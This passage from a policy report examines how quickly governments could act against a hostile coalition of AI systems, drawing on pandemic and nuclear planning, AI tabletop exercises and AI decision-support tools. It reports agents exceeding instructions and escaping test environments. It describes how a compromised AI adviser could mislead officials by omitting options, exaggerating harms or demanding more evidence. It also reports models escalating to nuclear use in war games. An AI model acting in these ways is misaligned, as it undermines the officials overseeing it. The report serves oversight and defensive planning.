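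This second analysis is more convincing about deaths because it corrects two known errors. But rich countries also tend to score higher, so it is hard to tell how much their planning contributed. Neither analysis measured how long governments took to decide. The American case suggests that a government can have laboratories, plans and trained staff and still use them late.

### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

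Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from the British government, the health service and local authorities took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated an influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and drew 22 lessons. The government set up a board to act on them, but later moved many of the staff to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. By the summer of 2020, it had still not finished acting on most of the lessons.

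One product of this work was the draft law behind the Coronavirus Act, so Cygnus probably did save time at the decision stage.

The exercise could do little to help officials accept sooner that a pandemic was under way, because it began in the seventh week of a simulated pandemic, when that was already beyond doubt. In early 2020 the government spent the equivalent weeks working out how serious the threat was and whether it could stop the virus from spreading. Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise in February 2016, simulated a coronavirus outbreak and raised the need for contact tracing and quarantine, but few people outside government knew of its findings until after the real pandemic began. The public inquiry into the pandemic has since recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish what they learn from exercises.

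The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Nineteen federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals practiced responding to an influenza outbreak. In the scenario, tourists brought the virus from China to Chicago, and it killed 586,000 Americans. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, and the country ran short of masks and other supplies.

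The first reports from Wuhan came less than five months after Crimson Contagion ended. The White House later said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines, which did not address the other problems. In 2020 the health department led the federal response until mid-March, when the emergency management agency FEMA took over, almost seven weeks after the country declared a public health emergency. Hospitals also ran short of masks. The exercise had identified both problems but could not force anyone to solve them.

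### Nuclear launch options

The American procedure for launching nuclear weapons is an extreme example of how much time planning can save. A Russian missile would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After officers check the warning and reach the president, the president may have as little as six minutes to decide. Planners have therefore chosen the targets, assigned the weapons and drafted the orders in advance. A military aide carries a summary of the options in a briefcase. The president chooses one and reads out a code to prove their identity, and nobody else has to agree. The first land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes later.

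The president can decide so quickly because planners have already made most of the decisions. In 1961, Kennedy had very few options. The main plan for a first strike would have used more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, its allies and China, even if China had stayed out of the war. Planners later added smaller options, but a president still cannot design a new one in six minutes.

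The procedure also leaves little time to question the warning. On 9 November 1979, screens in American command centres showed what looked like a large Soviet attack, because data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly for independent evidence, saw no missiles and called off the alert within minutes, before anyone asked the president to make a decision.

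Nuclear war planners know that the threat is a missile and roughly how long it takes to arrive. Those preparing for an AI coalition know much less about what it would do, so a short list of prepared shutdowns might not include the right one. A mistaken shutdown would be easier to correct than a mistaken nuclear strike, however, as long as it only pauses systems and doesn't destroy them.

### Fantasy documents

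The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", mainly serve to reassure people. Organisations write them for disasters they have little or no experience of, and defend them with doubtful comparisons. During the Cold War, for example, American planners compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war with evacuating coasts before a hurricane.

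Another of Clarke's cases is the plan for oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound. The companies that ran the local oil terminal had promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service, and it took about 14 hours to arrive. Even if it had arrived on time, the companies would have had far too little equipment for a spill of that size. The plan may have done harm, because regulators and residents who believed it had less reason to demand better preparation.

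Defenders of planning reply that it can help even when the plan itself is useless, because the people involved get to know one another. New York City kept its emergency command centre at 7 World Trade Center, which collapsed on 11 September 2001. Within days officials had built a replacement on a pier in the Hudson River, where they had been preparing a bioterrorism exercise for 12 September. The disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf attribute this partly to working relationships officials had formed before the attacks.

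Clarke's argument and this reply are compatible, because officials can learn whom to call without promising the public that a plan will work. An exercise on AI might be worth holding just for the contacts officials would make, but only if it includes the people who would have to act, such as engineers at cloud companies. Clarke's warning also applies to AI, since nobody has much experience of stopping a hostile group of AI systems and planners have to draw on experience with cyberattacks and pandemics.

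### Exercises on AI

Many government exercises on AI have been about attacks by people. In June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information after an attack involving an AI system. On 27 April 2026 the US Army invited senior executives from OpenAI, Google and other companies to discuss how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent played China.

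RAND has run the exercises that come closest to rehearsing a response to an AI coalition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which participants played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems worldwide.

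Participants in all four exercises spent time discussing who had attacked. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, whereas an attack by rogue AI agents would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A plan that applied only to attacks by AI agents would not have helped them in the first week. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Preparing these steps could save more time than preparing for one enemy, because officials could take them before agreeing on what was happening.

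In every exercise, participants also wanted to shut down systems that might be infected, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran them. Some suggested physical off switches, since the agents might have taken over any software switch. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a detailed response plan and thought the United States had not done the work needed to write one.

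These opinions are useful, but they do not measure speed. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. The organisers also decided how long each part lasted and when the advisers learned the truth, so the exercises could not show how long a real government would take to find out.

Officials in Europe had similar trouble recognising a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the state had publicly backed its developer. Without agreed thresholds, participants spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Restricting the model would also have meant admitting a government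 mistake. In the second half, a similar model appeared that anyone could download, and the officials lost most of their leverage because no single company could switch it off.

#### British and American preparations

Britain was late to start planning for a loss of control of AI. In February 2026 a minister said that one department's AI risk register included such scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Risk Register, whose scenarios guide emergency planning, listed AI only as a chronic risk. Another member of Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for a loss of control. In its answer in March, the government described research and legislation but mentioned no plan or exercise, according to the same source.

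The government moved faster after the incidents of the summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one of which will build a capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that by October officials were working out how to respond, and notes that such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than those governments are designed to handle. Neither announcement mentions an exercise. In December the Institute for Government, a think tank, was still offering advice on how to prepare in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

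The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, another British think tank, has urged the government to test its readiness regularly with leading AI companies. The centre also wants ministers to have emergency powers to direct those companies and restrict access to their models, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It would make sense to include these powers in the exercises, because an exercise could show whether the powers work.

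In October 2026, three US federal agencies published ten practices for incidents with rogue AI agents. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reports that they cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They may help a company write a plan, but nobody has to adopt or practise them.

#### What the companies are planning for

According to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe. They expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. In October, many people in the industry thought a major event would happen within 6 to 12 months.

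Most of this planning is about politics. The companies expect a public revolt and calls to shut AI down, and they are trying to educate members of Congress to influence the laws that follow. Such plans would not shorten the response to the attack itself, although better-informed legislators might accept a later warning more quickly. OpenAI told Curi that its teams also discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises. It did not say whether anyone practises stopping a model, and Anthropic declined to comment.

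#### Who has stopped a real system

None of the published accounts of these exercises describes anyone using real authority to stop an AI system. Participants advised an imaginary president or sat in an imaginary cabinet, and no engineer had to disconnect anything. The real tests came from incidents, and in two of them an organisation was stopping its own work. Narayan told Parliament that the UK's AI Security Institute stopped all relevant activity after its agents had acted beyond their instructions. In September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. The American order of June 2026 tested a government's authority over a company, but the company cooperated and the models had not escaped.

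A government could learn more from a drill on a harmless model. The official with the legal power to do so would order a company to isolate the model, and observers would time each step until it was offline. This would measure decision and execution, the stages that plans are most likely to shorten. Observers would learn little about acceptance, because everyone would know that the danger was invented. Organisers could plant realistic signs of an attack without warning the staff who monitor for them, but those staff might then mistake the next real sign for another drill.

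## AI-drafted options and decision support

A plan written years earlier may not fit the crisis that arrives, and officials with only hours to act cannot easily write a new one. AI models can draft one in seconds, but people still have to check the draft and agree to it, which limits how much time the AI can save.

### What faster drafting can save

Officials choosing a response have to collect evidence, draft options, predict the effects of each, hear objections and look for a version everyone can accept. AI can speed up much of this work, but it cannot make a reluctant ally trust the proposal.

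A formula from computer engineering shows how much the whole decision gains. It is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to explain why adding processors to a computer helps less than people expect. Suppose a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. A job that took 1 unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

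If drafting takes 30 per cent of the time needed for a decision and becomes ten times faster, the new total is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so the whole decision is only 1.37 times faster. Even instant drafting would make it no more than 1.43 times faster, because the other 70 per cent takes as long as before.

In the earlier example of AI agents copying themselves onto rented computers, officials spent 10 hours on the decision. Suppose they divided those hours as follows, and that AI makes the first five steps ten times faster:

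| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | 1.5 | 0.15 | Check that it is genuine |
| Drafting options | 3 | 0.3 | Reject those that would not work |
| Simulating outcomes | 0.5 | 0.05 | Question the assumptions |
| Summarising objections | 1 | 0.1 | Raise the objections |
| Finding a compromise | 1 | 0.1 | Accept or refuse it |
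| Bargaining and consent | 3 | 3 | All of it |
| Total | 10 | 3.7 | |

The decision becomes 2.7 times faster, and the response time falls from 84 hours to 77.7. The officials still miss the 72-hour window by almost six hours, because they spent 60 hours doubting the warning. The table leaves out the time they need for the work in the last column. If that work takes two hours, the decision takes 5.7 hours.

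A good draft can also shorten the bargaining, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. In the earlier model, 32 governments took about four days to sign an undisputed text, and three rounds of amendments took about 12 days. If software predicted their objections well enough for the first text to pass, they would save about eight days even if no government signed faster. Finding compromises may be the most valuable use of AI in a slow alliance.

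### The Air Force's planning experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that compared military planners with AI tools. After the first, it said that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In the second, planners had to choose aircraft and weapons to strike a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, which is about 400 times as many plans per minute.

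Some of the AI plans would not have worked. A general involved in the project said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and take an expert to find. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account by Henley, put the software's accuracy on par with people's. Both accounts may be right, since people also make mistakes and the developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

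Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent one minute on each solution would need about five hours to read those for one problem. Software can pick out the best few, but then it has made part of the decision.

In the third experiment, American, Canadian and British personnel faced less familiar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, only 48 per cent of which were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable.

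The comparison put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, explains that the organisers deliberately took the planners outside their normal training and gave them about 20 pages of new material. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet in that material beforehand so that its software could use them, which nobody would have done for a crisis that began an hour earlier. Ohlund also says that none of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations.

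Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. If all 13 took equally long, making one ten times faster would make the whole process only 1.07 times faster.

The Air Force therefore tried combining three tools in May 2026. Together they identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and produced courses of action. One captain said the team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. This is one participant's impression, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. But commanders would probably notice something closer to this five- or sixfold gain over a whole task than to the 400-fold gain in writing plans.

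### Consultations and laws

Governments also use AI to read what the public tells them. Public Sector Executive reports that the British government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, so even instant software would only have cut the total from 24 hours to 22. The responses helped the government decide to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales.

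That is still a large saving, because officials can take months to analyse a consultation by hand. The quality of the analysis is harder to judge. Consult reportedly matched two expert groups 83 per cent of the time, while the groups matched each other only 55 per cent of the time. These figures cannot both be simple agreement rates for the same set of judgements. If Consult matched each group on 83 per cent of them, the groups could differ on at most 34 per cent, because Consult would have to differ from one group wherever the two disagreed. They would therefore agree on at least 66 per cent.

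*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 in an earlier Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. F1 combines the share of the correct themes the tool found with the share of its labels that were correct.

Governments rarely hold public consultations during an emergency, but they may receive thousands of messages from hospitals and companies about which computers they depend on. A tool like Consult could sort these messages before officials decide what to shut down.

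In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a more ambitious system, which would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest changes. Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* repeats the government's claim that the system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* notes that this figure is a projection by officials.

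If the projection means 70 per cent less time, Amdahl's law implies that research, drafting and other work that AI can do must now take up at least 70 per cent of the time. That is more plausible in the UAE than in most democracies, because the country's Federal National Council can debate bills but cannot block them.

The government does not seem to have published any measurement of the time the system has saved. It has since set out principles in a white paper that, according to Pinsent Masons, puts coherent and clear legislation ahead of "faster law". It has also assigned the plan to a new Regulatory Intelligence Office. In January 2026 the cabinet's secretary-general said that AI may inform decisions but that authority must stay with people (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)). If officials keep to that, the time they take to read and approve the system's work will limit how fast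 the process can go.

### AI as a mediator

Drafting a law is easier than getting people who disagree to accept it. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Habermas Machine, a system that helps people with different views find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model then drafts possible group statements, for instance 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule uses those predictions to choose one. The members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

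*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all in the United Kingdom. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards.

The machine wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. But discussing one question still took about 15 minutes, because people had to read, write and vote. If a human mediator had added five minutes, the discussion would have taken about 1.3 times as long.

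*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that such rankings cannot show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the machine found wording they could all tolerate. In an emergency, tolerable wording may be enough for a quick agreement, as it was when NATO invoked Article 5 in 2001. But members who read the same sentence differently may not find out until they have to carry it out.

#### Later experiments

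AI can also help a group combine what its members know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by sharing facts. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and argued against early agreement. Of these groups, 56.5 per cent unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of the others.

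In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real money among charities. Groups with an AI facilitator came no closer to agreement than groups without one, but participants preferred having it. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the discussion under the same conditions.

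The tasks probably explain much of the difference. One had a correct answer that members could find by exchanging facts, while the other depended on what each person valued. A crisis team that has not yet shared what its members know might therefore benefit more from a facilitator than governments arguing over whose data centres to shut down would.

AI agents can also save time by deliberating for people who are absent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an agent interviews its user and then takes part in discussions on the user's behalf. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity score 0.745) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. The agents may have been giving the model's usual answer instead of their users' views. A government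 that let an agent answer for it in seconds could agree to something it did not want.

The research organisation Forethought has sketched a fast facilitation tool that would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, map where they disagree, propose next steps and revise them when people complain. In another sketch, each party has its own AI negotiator, and a neutral system hears their confidential positions and searches for a deal. Both are proposals, and Forethought has not reported results for either. It acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations is not yet possible, and that nobody knows how to make an AI negotiator reliably serve a person's real interests. If those problems were solved, such tools could shorten the bargaining itself, which faster drafting mostly cannot do.

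### Relying on AI too much or too little

People may accept an AI's advice because checking it takes effort. Researchers call this automation bias. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier trials where an AI contradicted their first answer, the results were:

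| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected a correct recommendation | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row looks reassuring partly because its percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, about 8 per cent of cadets and 18 per cent of the public would follow it. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the cadets also did better in practice rounds, and the public took the survey three years earlier.

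Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. If officials do the same, AI will save them less time than its speed suggests. They may also miss a correct warning. According to Kahn and colleagues, the computer on the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew shot it down.

All the participants had to answer before they saw the recommendation, which may have made them more attached to their own view. An official who is given an AI draft before writing anything is in a different position. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that most people in its experiments either kept close to the AI's text or hardly used it. The first draft can become an anchor that people adjust slightly instead of considering something different. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers began with the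 idea of an air strike and needed days to move away from it. A polished plan for the strike, ready within a minute, might have made that harder.

AI advice can also make people too willing to commit to an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people admitted ignorance less often after receiving AI advice, even though the advice was nearly always wrong and accuracy earned them more money. The effect may be different when the advice is usually right. But officials who don't yet know whether an attack comes from a foreign government or a group of AI agents need to be able to say so.

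More reliable software will not necessarily prevent these mistakes. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of them when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, presumably because they stopped checking.

### Models in simulated crises

An AI may also recommend more dangerous actions than people would. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

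King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of crisis games played by AI models, and that 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, and calmed crises only by becoming less aggressive.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in games without one. Its use of tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17 per cent of the time to every time, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. Its typical highest level of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threshold for strategic threats. Officials are most likely to ask an AI for a quick plan when time is short, so a test without time pressure might make the adviser look much more cautious than it would be in a real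 crisis.

The games don't show how often models would recommend nuclear war. Payne's scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines, so something other than the deadlines may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened because the game randomly made its chosen action more extreme, and only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. The models were also playing leaders trying to win, not advising someone who wants to avoid a war, and newer models have since replaced them.

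Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, considers what would happen if governments relied on such advisers against each other. In *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026), a chapter in a book on the geopolitics of AI, he describes having Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves. The results, which he calls anecdotal, suggested a future in which AI agents make dozens of strategic moves a day and even models that recognise the danger of escalation get drawn into escalating. His main worry is that leaders would be afraid to step in, because a government that paused to think would fall behind.

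### Maven and the Minab school strike

The American military already uses AI to choose targets faster. Its Maven system combines data from many sensors and helps identify what they show. Kahn and colleagues report that an army unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven reportedly took minutes to get commanders information that had previously taken hours or days.

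Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one target every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time. If 50 officers had worked around the clock, each would have had about 72 minutes per target. How thoroughly the military could check each target depended on how many people it assigned and how much it had checked before the war.

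One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the cause is disputed. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei said a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

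Several of these explanations could be true together. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, people working without AI could have made the same mistake. A faster system could still have made matters worse by leaving less time to check a recent image or follow up on a warning. Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether that happened in Minab.

Kahn and colleagues also distinguish automation bias from orders to trust a system more than it deserves. If the officers who approve strikes are following such orders, retraining them would not help much, because their superiors would have to change the procedure.

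### When the advisers may be compromised

These problems can arise even when the AI is trying to help. If officials suspect that AI systems are acting together against them, they also have to ask whether the AI systems advising them are part of the group. Copies of a suspected model may be summarising the intelligence, drafting the options and translating messages from allies.

Such an adviser could sway a decision without lying, by leaving out one option, exaggerating the harm from a shutdown or asking for more evidence until it was too late to act. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators shifted people's choices without being instructed to favour a charity, and the participants liked the process. A deliberate attempt to influence them could be even harder to notice.

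A government that stops using its AI advisers loses the time they were saving. In the example above, a decision that took 3.7 hours would again take 10, or longer if officials had forgotten how to do the work themselves. A coalition might therefore gain time by making officials distrust all their AI tools, including the harmless ones.

#### Independent models

One precaution is to put the same question to models from different developers and examine any disagreements closely. Suppose each of three models has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that something compromises all of them together, such as a coalition that spans several companies, adding more models cannot bring the probability below 5 per cent.

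Models from different developers may also be less independent than they seem. Low and colleagues compared their own agents with agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, and found that the outside agents' opinions were just as alike. This suggests that a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, though it is not evidence of a conspiracy. The models will also all be wrong together if they read the same false logs.

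An older model on a computer without an internet connection would be harder for a coalition to reach. It might draft worse plans, but officials could use it to check whether a newer model had left out an obvious option.

#### Human-written options

Officials can also keep a few options that people wrote and tested before the crisis, such as isolating certain data centres. They can start from these if they no longer trust their AI advisers. Otherwise, they can ask why an AI's proposal is better than the prepared one, so that they judge it against a baseline no AI chose. They should keep the options offline, because a coalition that had read them could prepare for each one.

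#### Time for objections

If AI makes drafting ten times faster, the officials in the example save 2.7 hours. They could use one of those hours to hear objections from people who had not seen the AI's draft, and still decide in 8.3 hours instead of 10. One group could write down its preferred action before reading the AI's advice, as Kahn and colleagues' participants did, and another could look for missing options. An AI can also raise objections, as in Córdova and colleagues' experiment, but a compromised AI might raise only weak ones.

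Nobody seems to have tested these precautions on a crisis team whose AI adviser was trying to mislead it. The organizers of a crisis exercise could do so fairly cheaply by secretly instructing the adviser to hide the best option and timing how long the team takes to notice.
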